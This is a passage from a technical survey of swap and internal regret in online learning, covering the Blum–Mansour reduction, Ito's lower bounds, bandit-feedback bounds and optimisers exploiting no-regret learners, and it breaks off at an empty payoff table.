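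Their proof uses the fact that the average regrets hardly change over a block of rounds that is long but still short compared with t, so the player takes many steps with nearly the same Q. After many steps the probability of each action is almost the same from one step to the next, so the flows nearly balance. The argument also requires the opponents' moves within the block to be nearly independent of the player's. This follows from the assumption that the opponents use regret matching too, because their own switching probabilities also hardly change. Hart and Mas-Colell cite later work by Cahn that extends the result to other opponents, as long as no single past move of the player has much influence on any one of their moves.

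Regret matching can fail against an adversary who reacts to the player's last move. Suppose there are two actions, μ = 2, and the adversary always puts loss 1 on the action the player chose last and 0 on the other. Since no regret exceeds 1, the player repeats the last action at least half the time. The two average regrets settle at about 1/3 each. The player then repeats the last action with probability 5/6 and loses about 0.83 per round, while either fixed action would have lost about 0.5. With equal regrets, the stationary distribution plays each action half the time, so it would also lose only 0.5.

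The chance of staying put, which Hart and Mas-Colell call friction, is necessary even when everybody follows the rule. Suppose two players each lose 0 if their actions match and 1 if they differ, and they start with different actions. If a player with any regret always switched, both would switch every round and never match. With friction, sooner or later one switches while the other stays. If this happens in round 2, neither player has any regret for their current action, so they keep matching.

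### Replacements as experts

Blackwell's theorem gives a guarantee of order √(TN), much worse than the √(T log N) that multiplicative weights achieves for external regret. Stoltz and Lugosi (2005), in *Internal Regret in On-Line Portfolio Selection*, achieved the smaller order for internal regret by converting any external-regret algorithm into one for internal regret. They were studying how to divide wealth among stocks, and in their 2003 conference paper's tests on real stock data, the new strategies usually earned more than some known ones.

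The conversion treats each replacement as an expert whose advice the learner may follow. The expert (i,j) recommends the learner's own distribution p_t with all the weight on i moved to j. There are N(N − 1) such experts, and in each round the learner does the following:

1. Run an external-regret algorithm on the experts' past losses to get a weight w_t(i,j) for each expert.
2. Find a distribution p_t that equals the weighted average of the experts' recommendations, and play it.
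3. After seeing ℓ_t, charge each expert the loss of its recommendation.

In step 2, the recommendations and p_t depend on each other, but the weights depend only on earlier rounds, so p_t is the only unknown. Moving p_t(i) from i to j with weight w_t(i,j) creates a flow of p_t(i)w_t(i,j), and the weighted average of the recommendations equals p_t exactly when the flow into each action equals the flow out. Finding p_t is therefore the same stationary-distribution problem as before, with the weights w_t in place of the regrets.

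Because p_t is the weighted average of the recommendations, the learner's loss in each round equals the average loss of the experts, weighted by w_t. The external-regret algorithm guarantees that this average is, in total, not much above the loss of any single expert. The amount by which the learner's loss exceeds that of expert (i,j) is

Σ_t p_t(i) [ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(j)]

which is the regret for having played i instead of j. The learner's internal regret is thus at most the external regret over the experts.

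With M experts, a well-tuned exponential-weights algorithm has external regret of at most √((T/2) ln M). Here M is less than N², so the internal regret is at most √(T ln N), which is only √2 times the external regret bound for N experts. For 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the internal regret bound is about 263, while the bound √((N − 1)T) from Blackwell's theorem is about 3,161.

The improvement comes from how the algorithm measures distance to the target. Hart and Mas-Colell's version uses Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of N(N − 1) regrets when only the largest matters. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, shows that a player can use exponential weights to approach a target with distance measured by the largest coordinate alone, and that the bound then depends on the number of coordinates only through its logarithm.

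External regret can be up to N times larger than internal regret. A learner can keep both of order √(T log N) by adding the N fixed actions to the list of experts, as *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) does.

### From internal to swap regret

The same conversion works for swap regret, with one expert for each of the N^N functions F from actions to actions. Expert F moves the weight on every action i to F(i). Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, gives a short proof for any set of replacement functions. The learner plays a distribution that the weighted average of the functions leaves unchanged, and its regret for not having used the best function in the set then equals the external regret over the set. Since ln(N^N) = N ln N, the swap regret is at most √((T/2) N ln N).

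With 20 actions, an algorithm that keeps a separate weight for each expert has 380 weights to update for internal regret and about 10²⁶ for swap regret. Blum and Mansour point out that applying Stoltz and Lugosi's method directly to swap regret therefore takes time of order at least N^N, where N is the number of actions.

The alternative was to run the fast algorithm for internal regret and use the inequality R_swap ≤ N · R_int. This gives a swap regret of at most N√(T ln N), which is larger than the bound for all N^N experts by a factor of order √N. With 20 actions, guaranteeing an average swap regret of 0.1 per round takes about 3,000 rounds with all the swap functions as experts, and about 120,000 with the internal-regret algorithm. Blum and Mansour showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the bound of order √(TN log N) by giving each action its own external-regret algorithm.

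## Building swap-regret algorithms from external-regret ones, 2005–2007

For each action i, swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by playing the best fixed substitute j whenever it played i. This is an external-regret problem in which round t is weighted by p_t(i), the probability that the learner plays i in that round. Blum and Mansour (2005; journal version 2007) run a separate copy of an external-regret algorithm for each of the N actions, and choose the learner's distribution so that the copies' guarantees add up to a guarantee on swap regret.

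### The reduction

The learner starts N copies of an external-regret algorithm such as multiplicative weights, one for each action. In each round it does the following:

1. Ask every copy i for a distribution over the N actions, and write these distributions as the rows of a matrix Q_t. The entry q_t(i,j) is the probability that copy i gives to action j.
2. Find a distribution p_t with p_t = p_t Q_t, and play it.
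3. After seeing ℓ_t, give copy i the loss vector p_t(i)ℓ_t, which is the true loss vector multiplied by the probability of action i.

Row i of the matrix Q_t is copy i's current advice on where to move the learner's weight on action i. Since p_t is a stationary distribution of Q_t, following all the copies' advice at once leaves p_t unchanged. Hartline describes this as delegation. The learner could pick copy i with probability p_t(i) and let that copy draw the action, and it would still play each action j with probability p_t(j). It therefore consults copy i with the same probability as it plays action i.

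Suppose there are two actions, copy 1 recommends (0.9, 0.1) and copy 2 recommends (0.4, 0.6). The flows between the actions balance when 0.1 p(1) = 0.4 p(2), so p = (0.8, 0.2). If the losses turn out to be (1, 0), the round looks like this:

| | Distribution | Loss vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0) | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Copy 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
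| Learner | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.80 |

The copies' losses add up to the learner's loss. If the copies use multiplicative weights with η = 0.5, copy 1 cuts its weight on action 1 by 40% and copy 2 cuts its own by 10%. Their next recommendations are about (0.84, 0.16) and (0.375, 0.625), and the learner's new distribution is about (0.71, 0.29).

For other choices of p, the copies' losses need not add up to the learner's loss. Suppose the learner plays (0.5, 0.5) and the losses are (0, 1). Each copy receives the vector (0, 0.5), and the copies lose 0.05 and 0.30, a total of 0.35. The learner loses 0.5, and the copies' guarantees do not cover the 0.15 difference.

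### The proof

Let R_i be a bound on the external regret of copy i, measured on the loss vectors that it receives. For every action j,

Σ_t p_t(i) Σ_k q_t(i,k) ℓ_t(k) ≤ Σ_t p_t(i) ℓ_t(j) + R_i

Now add up these inequalities over all N copies. On the left, the total weight on ℓ_t(k) is Σ_i p_t(i) q_t(i,k), which equals p_t(k) because p_t is stationary. The left side is therefore the learner's total loss L. On the right, each copy can have a different j, so set j = F(i) for any function F:

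L ≤ Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(F(i)) + Σ_i R_i

The double sum is the loss the learner would have had by applying F. Since the inequality holds for every F, the swap regret is at most Σ_i R_i.

If R_i is the regret that copy i actually incurs, rather than a bound on it, the two sides are equal for the best F. A better bound for this algorithm therefore has to come from a better bound on the copies' regrets.

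The copies don't have to run the same algorithm, but each needs a guarantee against a strong adversary, because copy i's loss vector p_t(i)ℓ_t depends on p_t, which depends on what copy i has just recommended. Multiplicative weights has such a guarantee. Hartline notes that the reduction fails for algorithms whose guarantees assume independent losses from a fixed distribution. Even if the true losses are of this kind, the factors p_t(i) change with the history of play.

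### From N√(T log N) to √(TN log N)

Multiplicative weights has external regret of at most 2√(T ln N) on losses between 0 and 1. Applying this bound to each of the N copies gives a swap regret of at most 2N√(T ln N). With 20 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 6,900, which is a poor guarantee because the learner's total loss cannot exceed 10,000.

This calculation assumes that every copy can have losses of up to 1 in every round, but copy i's losses in round t are at most p_t(i), and these probabilities add up to 1 across the copies. For example, a copy whose action the learner plays in only one round cannot have a regret above 1, yet the calculation allows it 2√(T ln N).

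To use this fact, Blum and Mansour need a base algorithm whose regret scales with the loss of its best action. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, call this a first-order bound. A zero-order bound, such as 2√(T ln N), depends on the number of rounds and the largest possible loss rather than the actual losses, so it doesn't shrink when most of a copy's losses are tiny.

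Let L_i be the total loss of the best action on copy i's loss vectors. A first-order bound limits copy i's regret to order √(L_i ln N) + ln N. Each L_i is at most Σ_t p_t(i), so the L_i add up to at most T. For a given total, a sum of square roots is largest when all the terms are equal, so

Σ_i √L_i ≤ √(N Σ_i L_i) ≤ √(NT)

The swap regret is then of order √(TN ln N) + N ln N, and the first term dominates once T exceeds N ln N. In the example, each of the 20 copies has 500 units of loss, so its regret is at most about 77 if we take the constant to be 2 and ignore the small additive term. The bound on the total is about 1,550 instead of 6,900.

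The sum of the L_i is also the loss after the best swap. One possible swap replaces every action with the best single action, so this sum is at most that action's loss, L_min. The bound therefore improves to order √(N L_min ln N) + N ln N when some action has a low total loss.

### Choosing the step size

To get regret of order √(L_i ln N), copy i of multiplicative weights should use a step size of about √(ln N / L_i). But L_i depends on how often the learner will play action i, which is unknown at the start. Blum and Mansour therefore ask for a base algorithm that doesn't need L_i as an input. One such algorithm guesses L_i and restarts with twice the guess whenever the losses exceed it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that adjusting the step size gradually avoids the restarts and gives a smaller additive term in the regret bound.

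There is also a simpler way, because only the sum of the regrets matters. In their book chapter, Blum and Mansour bound the regret of multiplicative weights against any action k by

η Σ_t ℓ_t(k)² + (ln N)/η

Copy i's squared loss in round t is at most p_t(i)², which is at most p_t(i). If all copies use the same η, their regrets add up to at most ηT + (N ln N)/η. Setting η = √(N ln N / T) gives a swap regret of at most 2√(TN ln N), provided T is at least 4N ln N. The learner needs to know only N and T.

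Exponential weights multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ) instead of 1 − ηℓ, which improves the constant in the regret bound. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives the bound for two actions, where copy i's regret is at most (ln 2)/η + (η/8) Σ_t p_t(i)². The same calculation for N actions gives a swap regret of at most √((T/2) N ln N), or about 550 in the example.

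This matches the bound for an algorithm that treats all N^N swap functions as experts, because the two algorithms are identical. Exponential weights gives expert F a weight of e^(−η × loss of F). The loss of F is a sum of N terms, one for the substitute F(i) of each action i, so the weight is a product of N factors. When the learner averages the advice of all N^N experts, the advice on action i therefore depends only on the factors for i, and it is the same as what copy i recommends. With 20 actions, the copies maintain 400 weights instead of about 10²⁶.

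Farina presents the reduction as a special case of the construction for arbitrary sets of replacement functions. That construction uses a single external-regret algorithm, which in this case splits into N smaller ones because the rows of Q can vary independently.

Stoltz and Lugosi's conversion works for any convex loss function, including the ones they used for stock portfolios. Blum and Mansour's works only for losses that are linear in p, because it splits the loss into a separate part for the weight on each action, and the loss of a portfolio is not a sum of separate losses for each stock.

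### Rounds needed for a given accuracy

Setting √((T/2) N ln N) equal to εT shows that an average swap regret of ε takes N ln N/(2ε²) rounds. The corresponding number for external regret is ln N/(2ε²), and adding up N zero-order bounds would give N² ln N/(2ε²). For ε = 0.1 the numbers are:

| Actions | External regret | Swap regret | Swap regret, zero-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 1,151 | 11,513 |
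| 1,000 | 345 | 345,000 | 345 million |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 691 million | 691 trillion |

In a two-player constant-sum game, low external regret is enough for the players to come close to optimal play, and they do so in a number of rounds proportional to log N. In other games, players who use the reduction need a number of rounds proportional to N log N to reach an ε-correlated equilibrium.

### The cost of a round

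In each round the learner updates N copies with N weights each, which takes about N² operations, and computes one stationary distribution, p_t. Solving for p_t by standard elimination takes about N³ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as the updates when there are 1,000 actions. Fast matrix multiplication lowers the exponent below 3, but the methods with the smallest exponents have generally been impractical.

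Finding an approximate stationary distribution takes less computation than finding an exact one. Ito (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret*, cites a method that finds an approximate one in little more than N² operations.

*Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives a simpler method. The learner starts with any distribution x_1, applies the matrix Q repeatedly to get x_2 = x_1 Q, x_3 = x_2 Q and so on, and plays the average of x_1, …, x_m. Applying Q to this average changes it by (x_{m+1} − x_1)/m, because all the other terms cancel. The learner's loss therefore differs from the sum of the copies' losses by at most 1/m per round.

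The averaging is necessary. If each of two copies recommends only the other copy's action, the sequence starting from (1, 0) alternates forever between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its average approaches the stationary distribution (0.5, 0.5). With m of order 1/ε, each round takes about N²/ε operations, and the 2024 paper shows that the number of rounds stays of order N log N/ε².

Cutting the computation further can slow learning badly. *More Efficient Internal-Regret-Minimizing Algorithms* (Greenwald, Li and Schudy, 2008) studies a learner who updates the previous round's distribution by taking a single step with the current matrix. The matrix is built from the learner's regrets, not from the recommendations of copies. It resembles the one in regret matching, but each regret is divided by the sum of all positive regrets instead of by a constant. The bound on average internal regret falls only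 as t^(−1/10) after t rounds, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many when the stationary distributions are exact. Greenwald, Li and Schudy obtained a better trade-off by spreading each exact computation over k rounds, while the learner keeps playing the last distribution it finished. This multiplies the number of rounds needed by at most about 4k.

Ito instead reduced the computation needed to update the copies. In his version, the learner draws one copy j from p_t, plays an action drawn from that copy's distribution, and gives the full loss vector ℓ_t to copy j alone. Each copy receives full-size losses in its own share of the rounds, so a zero-order bound is enough. If copy i receives T_i rounds, its regret is of order √(T_i ln N). Since the T_i add up to T, the total is again of order √(TN ln N). However, this bounds the expected regret against each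 fixed F, while the original reduction bounds distributional regret against the best F in hindsight on every sequence of losses.

### Is the factor N necessary?

Blum and Mansour left open whether low swap regret can be achieved in a number of rounds sublinear, or even logarithmic, in N.

The factor N in their bound comes from learners who concentrate on one action at a time, so that each copy receives full-size losses in only about T/N rounds. If a learner instead always puts weight 1/N on every action, the squared losses of each copy add up to at most T/N², and with a suitable step size its regret is at most √((T/2) ln N)/N. The N regrets then add up to no more than the bound for external regret. The open question is therefore whether an adversary can force a learner to concentrate on many actions in turn.

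Blum and Mansour give an example that shows why it is difficult to force large swap regret. They divide the T rounds into N blocks, one for each action. Every loss is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, except that in block i the probability that action i has loss 1 is lower by 1/T. With 100 actions and a million rounds, a learner who plays the favoured action in each block has the smallest possible expected loss. But in each block of 10,000 rounds, some other action has a total loss about 125 lower by chance, so the learner's swap regret over the 100 blocks is about 12,500. A learner who plays action 1 throughout has a swap regret of only about 1,250, and its expected loss is higher by less than 1 over the million rounds. To force large swap regret, the adversary has to make staying with one action add substantially to the learner's loss.

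Blum and Mansour found an adversary that forces regret of order √(TN), but only for realised-action regret. Under that measure, luck adds to regret even if the learner's distribution never changes, as with the coin-flip losses in the first section. Their algorithm's realised-action regret is of order √(TN log N), so the two bounds differ only by a factor of order √(log N). Under distributional regret, a learner can avoid this luck by spreading its weight and changing it slowly, so the lower-bound argument no longer works. Blum and Mansour did not know whether a comparable lower bound holds in that case. In 2023 Dagan and colleagues and Peng and Rubinstein showed that it does not, because for any fixed ε, average swap regret can be brought down to ε in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log N.

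## The minimax rate for N actions and the bandit case, 2005–2020

Against coin-flip losses, a learner who spreads its play evenly over all N actions has realised-action swap regret of at least order √(TN) through luck alone. Staying with one action avoids most of this regret, even where switching has a slightly lower expected loss, as in Blum and Mansour's example with N blocks. A lower-bound proof therefore needs an adversary that penalises staying with one action. Blum and Mansour use an adaptive adversary that counts how often the learner has drawn each action and penalises overuse.

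### An adversary that blocks overused actions

In the simplest version, any action that the learner has already played loses 1 in every later round. Half of the N actions, while still unplayed, lose 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip in each round, and the other half lose exactly 1/2. Suppose T is less than N/2, so that unplayed actions of both kinds always remain. In each round the learner has two options:

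- **Play a new action.** The expected loss is 1/2. Some unplayed coin-flip action is available as a substitute, and the better of the two loses 1/4 less on average than the action played. The function F can send the new action to whichever action did best in that round.
- **Repeat an old action.** The loss is 1, and no substitute can lose more than that, so F still does no harm.

Either way, the learner's expected loss plus twice the expected saving from F rises by at least 1 per round, so it is at least T after T rounds. If the expected saving is below T/8, the expected loss is above 3T/4. Some unplayed action of the second kind has a total loss of exactly T/2, so in that case the expected external regret is at least T/4. The expected swap regret is therefore at least T/8 in every case. With 1,000 actions and 400 rounds, it is at least 50 for any algorithm.

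In longer games this bound stays at (N − 1)/16, so it shows only that reaching an average regret of ε takes on the order of N/ε rounds. To get a bound of order √(TN), Blum and Mansour block an action once the learner has played it 8T/N times, which means that it loses 1 in every later round. The learner makes only T plays, so it can block at most N/8 actions, and at least 3N/8 of each kind stay open to the end. The proof again has two cases.

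1. The learner spends at least a quarter of the rounds, on average, on blocked actions. Its expected loss is then at least T/4 + (3T/4)/2 = 5T/8. Some open action has lost exactly T/2, so the regret is at least T/8.
2. The learner plays open actions in more than 3T/4 of the rounds. Actions with fewer than T/(4N) plays account for at most T/4 of these rounds, and no action accounts for more than 8T/N. The remaining T/2 rounds must therefore involve at least N/16 different actions, each with at least T/(4N) plays.

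In the second case the adversary gains from luck. Let T_i be the number of rounds in which the learner played action i. Each coin-flip action has at least a one-in-three chance of losing no more than T_i/2 − √T_i/5 in those rounds. There are N/2 such actions, so with very high probability more than N/8 of them do this well, and the learner cannot have blocked them all. Replacing i with one that is still open saves at least √T_i/5, which is at least √(T/N)/10. Over N/16 actions, this gives

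E[R_swap] ≥ √(TN)/160 − 1

The 1 covers the small chance that no substitute arises by luck. For one action and one number of plays, this chance is at most e^(−N/144). The proof needs substitutes for all N actions and all possible numbers of plays at once, so the theorem requires N ≤ T ≤ e^(N/288)/√N. No T satisfies both inequalities until N reaches about 3,500. With 10,000 actions, T can be as large as 10 trillion. For 100 million rounds, the bound is then about 6,250, or 0.00006 per round, so the theorem shows how regret grows but gives little information about its size in practice.

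The bound depends on how regret is scored. Under distributional regret, a learner who plays uniformly at random against this adversary blocks no actions and has regret of only order √(T log N).

### The missing logarithm

In 2020 Ito analysed almost the same adversary more carefully and raised this lower bound by a factor of √(log N), so that it matches the realised-action regret of Blum and Mansour's algorithm up to a constant factor.

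Suppose again that there are 10,000 actions and 100 million rounds, and that the learner plays each action 10,000 times. For any action i, the best of the 5,000 coin-flip actions loses about 180 less than i in the rounds when the learner played i. This lead is of order √(n log N) after n plays, and the logarithm comes from picking the best of many actions. Blum and Mansour's proof cannot use this lead because it allows for the worst case, in which the 1,250 actions that the learner may have blocked are exactly the best substitutes for i. The best remaining action is ahead of i by only about 34, which is of order √n.

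In Ito's proof, the learner has only one set of blocked actions, while each action i has its own list of lucky substitutes, determined by the coin flips in its own rounds. Blocking the best substitutes for one action therefore does little to protect the others. Ito considers the √N luckiest substitutes for each action, which is 100 in the example. The hundredth is still ahead by about 100, because log(√N) is half of log N. A fixed set of N/8 actions contains an action's whole list with probability at most (1/4)^√N, or about 10⁻⁶⁰ in the example. So even if the learner chose the set after seeing all the losses, it would very probably cover the whole list for at most N/64 actions.

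The bound then follows by counting:

- If the learner mostly avoids blocked actions, then with probability at least 1/2 at least N/16 actions have T/(4N) plays or more.
- For at least 3N/64 of these, the √N-th luckiest substitute is ahead by at least √(T_i log N)/8.
- The learner has blocked the whole list for at most N/64 of them, which leaves N/32 actions, each with a saving of at least √(T log N / N)/16.

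The savings add up to √(TN log N)/512. Allowing for the cases in which one of these steps fails, Ito obtains

E[R_swap] ≥ 2⁻¹¹ √(TN log N)

The learner can still influence the outcome by using past losses to decide when to play each action. One NeurIPS reviewer of Ito's paper suspected an error here, because the losses no longer look like independent coin flips once we know which rounds the learner chose for each action. The proof avoids this by considering every possible assignment of rounds to actions in advance. There are N^T assignments, and the argument fails for each with probability at most 2e^(−N^(3/2)/128), so the total failure probability is small as long as T log N is at most N^(3/2)/256. The reviewer accepted this after Ito's reply.

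The price is a restricted theorem, which holds for N ≥ 2⁶⁴ and

4N log N ≤ T ≤ N^(3/2)/(2⁸ log N)

The theorem needs some lower limit on T, because swap regret cannot exceed T. Ito notes that a minor change to the proof raises the upper limit on T to nearly N², and conjectures that no upper limit is needed. For longer games, Blum and Mansour's √(TN) lower bound still holds within its own range, so the proved upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(log N).

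The matching upper bound must also account for the randomness of the drawn actions. For a fixed function F, the saving on the drawn actions differs from the saving on the learner's distributions by a sum of T terms with mean zero. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, with high probability this difference is at most about √(2TN ln N) for all N^N functions at once. Adding the distributional guarantee of √((T/2) N ln N) gives a total of about 2.1 √(TN ln N). For an adaptive adversary, realised actions and T in Ito's range, the minimax rate is therefore √(TN log N) up to a constant, although the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 4,000. In the same model, reaching an average regret of ε takes on the order of N log N/ε² rounds. The much faster algorithms of 2023 avoid this limit only because their regret is measured on their distributions.

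### Updating one copy per round

Ito's paper also contains the reduction in which the learner draws one copy j from p_t, draws its action i from that copy's distribution, and passes the round's losses to copy j alone. Because p_t is stationary, i and j have the same distribution, so for any fixed F the expected loss of F(i) equals that of F(j). The proof can therefore compare the learner with F(j) instead of F(i). In the rounds assigned to copy j, F(j) is one fixed action, so copy j's external-regret guarantee applies.

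If the base algorithm has external regret r(T), with r concave, the expected swap regret against any fixed F is at most N · r(T/N). The reduction works with any such algorithm, including those for bandit feedback.

The computational saving depends on the base algorithm. Blum and Mansour update all N copies in every round, and Ito updates one. With multiplicative weights and 1,000 actions, this reduces the work on the copies from about a million operations to about a thousand. But the learner also has to compute a stationary distribution, which takes roughly N² operations even with the fastest approximate methods, so the total work falls by a constant factor at most. The saving is large when each update takes a lot of computation. If one update takes N³ operations, the work per round falls from order N⁴ to order N³.

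Ito also compares the reduction with a 2017 method by Mohri and Yang, which replaces the separate computation of stationary distributions with about N² log T operations per round but still updates every copy. Ito's reduction is faster when an update of the base algorithm takes substantially more than N operations. One of the reviewers pointed out that, since only one row of the matrix changes in each round, the learner could save further computation by updating a decomposition of the matrix instead of starting again.

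### Sharing one observed loss among the copies

Under bandit feedback the learner sees only the loss of the action k that it played, and every copy has to learn from that one number. Blum and Mansour describe the problem in terms of gains, b_t(j) = 1 − ℓ_t(j). After playing k, the learner credits copy i with the amount

p_t(i) q_t(i,k) b_t(k) / p_t(k)

The credits add up to b_t(k), because Σ_i p_t(i) q_t(i,k) = p_t(k) when p_t is stationary. The fraction would be the probability that copy i was drawn, given that the action was k, if the learner had first drawn a copy from p_t and then an action from that copy's distribution. Ito's method gives all the credit to the copy actually drawn, while Blum and Mansour's gives each copy its average share.

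In the earlier example, the two copies recommend (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), so p = (0.8, 0.2). If the learner plays action 2 and gains 0.5, copy 1's share is 0.8 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.4 and copy 2's is 0.2 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.6, so they receive 0.2 and 0.3. Copy 1 then divides its credit by its own probability for action 2, as bandit algorithms do, and records an estimate of 0.2/0.1 = 2. The learner plays action 2 with probability 0.2, so the estimate averages 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This equals the gain that copy 1 would have been shown for action 2 under full information, p(1) × b(2) = 0.8 × 0.5.

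A bandit algorithm normally assumes that the actions it observes come from its own distribution, but here they come from p_t, so a copy that almost never recommends action 2 may observe it constantly. Blum and Mansour therefore need a base algorithm whose guarantee holds for any sequence of observed actions. Exp3, the standard bandit version of exponential weights, has such a guarantee.

### The sequence of bandit bounds

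Exp3 has external regret of order √(TN log N), and summing this over N copies gives Blum and Mansour's swap regret bound of order N√(TN log N). At that rate, reaching an average swap regret of ε takes on the order of N³ log N/ε² rounds. Gilles Stoltz's 2005 thesis improved the bound to N√(T log N), but its algorithm takes exponential time. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, first published in 2019, still listed Stoltz's bound as the best known.

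One of the reviewers of Ito's paper wondered whether a better analysis of Blum and Mansour's own reduction would remove the extra factor of √N. It does, by the argument that worked under full information. Exp3's guarantee limits the regret of each copy to (N ln N)/γ, where γ is the algorithm's exploration rate, plus two terms that are each at most γ times the gains available to that copy. Copy i's gains in round t are at most p_t(i), so across all the copies they add up to at most T. With the same γ for every copy, the swap regret is at most

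2γT + (N² ln N)/γ

The best γ makes this 2√2 · N√(T ln N), provided T is at least (N² ln N)/2. *V-Learning* (2021), which studies players in games with many stages, reaches the same order by adapting the reduction to another family of external-regret algorithms. Its guarantee also holds when some rounds count more than others in the regret.

Ito's reduction removes the logarithm. It can use a bandit algorithm with external regret of order √(TN), which Audibert and Bubeck found in 2009. Each copy then handles about T/N rounds with regret of order √(N × T/N) = √T, so the N copies together have regret of order N√T. The table leaves out constants, and its last column assumes 100 actions and ε = 0.1.

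| Bound | Swap regret | Rounds for average regret ε | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour | N√(TN log N) | N³ log N/ε² | polynomial | 460 million |
| Stoltz | N√(T log N) | N² log N/ε² | exponential | 4.6 million |
| Ito | N√T | N²/ε² | polynomial | 1 million |
| *V-Learning* | N√(T log N) | N² log N/ε² | polynomial | 4.6 million |
| Lower bound (Ito) | √(TN log N) | N log N/ε² | | 46,000 |

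For small ε, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about N, up to logarithms. Ito's upper bound is on the expected regret against each fixed F, whereas the lower bound is on the regret against the best F in hindsight, which also benefits from chance. For regret against a fixed F, the bandit lower bound for external regret still applies, so on the order of N/ε² rounds are necessary.

This difference in measurement does not account for the gap, because random variation adds at most the order of √(TN log N), which is less than N√T when N is large. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) uses this argument for a learner that, like Ito's, updates only the copy it has drawn. The proof bounds the regret of all copies with high probability, using a version of Exp3 designed for such bounds, then applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality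 to every swap function at once.

The lower bound is probably the weaker side, since Ito's adversary makes no use of the limited feedback and forces the same regret on a learner who sees every loss. For external regret, bandit feedback raises the minimax rate from √(T log N) to √(TN), because the learner has to use rounds to search for the good action. A swap-regret bound of order N√T would need an adversary that makes the learner search separately for most of its N copies, even though every observed loss is informative for all of them. Ito suggests that the techniques behind the external-regret bound may help.

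Dagan and colleagues still described the gap as open in 2023, although they closed it up to logarithmic factors for constant ε, where about N rounds are enough. No work up to November 2026 appears to have closed it for small ε.

*Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) implies another limit on bandit learners. It gives a tight lower bound on the number of action pairs that an ε-correlated equilibrium of a two-player game must use in the worst case, even in constant-sum games. T rounds of realised play contain at most T different pairs, so players who want their record of play to serve as the approximate equilibrium need at least as many rounds as this bound, however they learn. The limit comes from the equilibria rather than from the difficulty of learning under bandit feedback, so it leaves the gap between N and N² open.

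## Swap regret against an opponent who exploits the learner, 2018–2026

The adversaries in the lower-bound proofs aim only to raise the learner's regret. An opponent in a game has its own payoffs, and if it knows how the learner picks actions, it can plan around that. Low external regret does not stop the opponent from profiting this way, but low swap regret limits how much it can gain. This is the second reason to want low swap regret, alongside convergence to correlated equilibrium.

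### A seller who knows the buyer's algorithm

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), Braverman, Mao and colleagues studied a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. The item's value to the buyer varies randomly each round, and only the buyer knows it. The buyer chooses bids with a low-external-regret algorithm, running a separate copy for each value.

Suppose the value is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, so it averages 1/2. A seller who always posts the same price earns at most 1/4 per round, which prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve. Now suppose the buyer may bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. The item is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. Multiplicative weights nearly always chooses the bid with the better record so far:

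- With value 1, the buyer never loses by buying and keeps buying throughout.
- With value 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second. The total stays positive until the last round, so the buyer again keeps buying.
- With value 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 per purchase and then loses 3/4, so the total reaches zero after two thirds of the game and the buyer stops.

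The seller earns T/6 between rounds T/2 and 2T/3, when the buyer buys at every value, and another T/6 in the last third, when the buyer buys half the time. The total is T/3, compared with T/4 from a fixed price. By adding more bids and timing their free and expensive periods, the seller can collect nearly T/2, the full value of the items to the buyer. The same auction works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several buyers.

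These results hold for all mean-based algorithms, which almost never play an action whose total loss so far is clearly above that of the best action. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both mean-based. The results also require a buyer who is willing to bid more than the item is worth. Against buyers who never overbid, the seller can still beat a fixed price by setting a minimum bid and lowering it over time, which earns 7T/24 in the example.

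The buyer with value 1/2 would have done better by behaving like the buyer with value 1/4, who stopped in time. Braverman and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that has low regret compared with playing as if the value were lower. Against a buyer who uses this algorithm, the seller earns at most the best fixed-price revenue plus a vanishing amount per round.

### The Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, moved from auctions to general two-player games between a learner and an optimiser who knows the learner's algorithm. The optimiser's Stackelberg value V is the most it can earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible, with ties broken in the optimiser's favour. In the auction, V is 1/4.

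The optimiser can earn almost V per round against any learner with low external regret by playing its announced strategy in every round. If the learner is indifferent between several responses, the optimiser changes the strategy slightly so that the desired response beats all others by some margin κ. Each round in which the learner plays something else then adds at least κ to its regret, so a learner with regret R does this at most R/κ times. The argument fails if another of the learner's strategies does at least as well as the desired response against every optimiser strategy.

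With several learners, the optimiser may earn less than V. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners. The usual definition of V assumes that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium, which low regret does not ensure. If the definition lets them respond with a correlated equilibrium instead, the optimiser can again guarantee the resulting value.

Deng and colleagues show that an optimiser facing a single learner cannot earn more than V in constant-sum games, or when the learner has only two actions, because the learner's swap regret is then at most twice its external regret. When the learner has three actions, the optimiser can earn more than V in some games.

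### Beating a learner that follows past averages

In Deng and colleagues' example, rescaled here, the first number in each cell is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's loss:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
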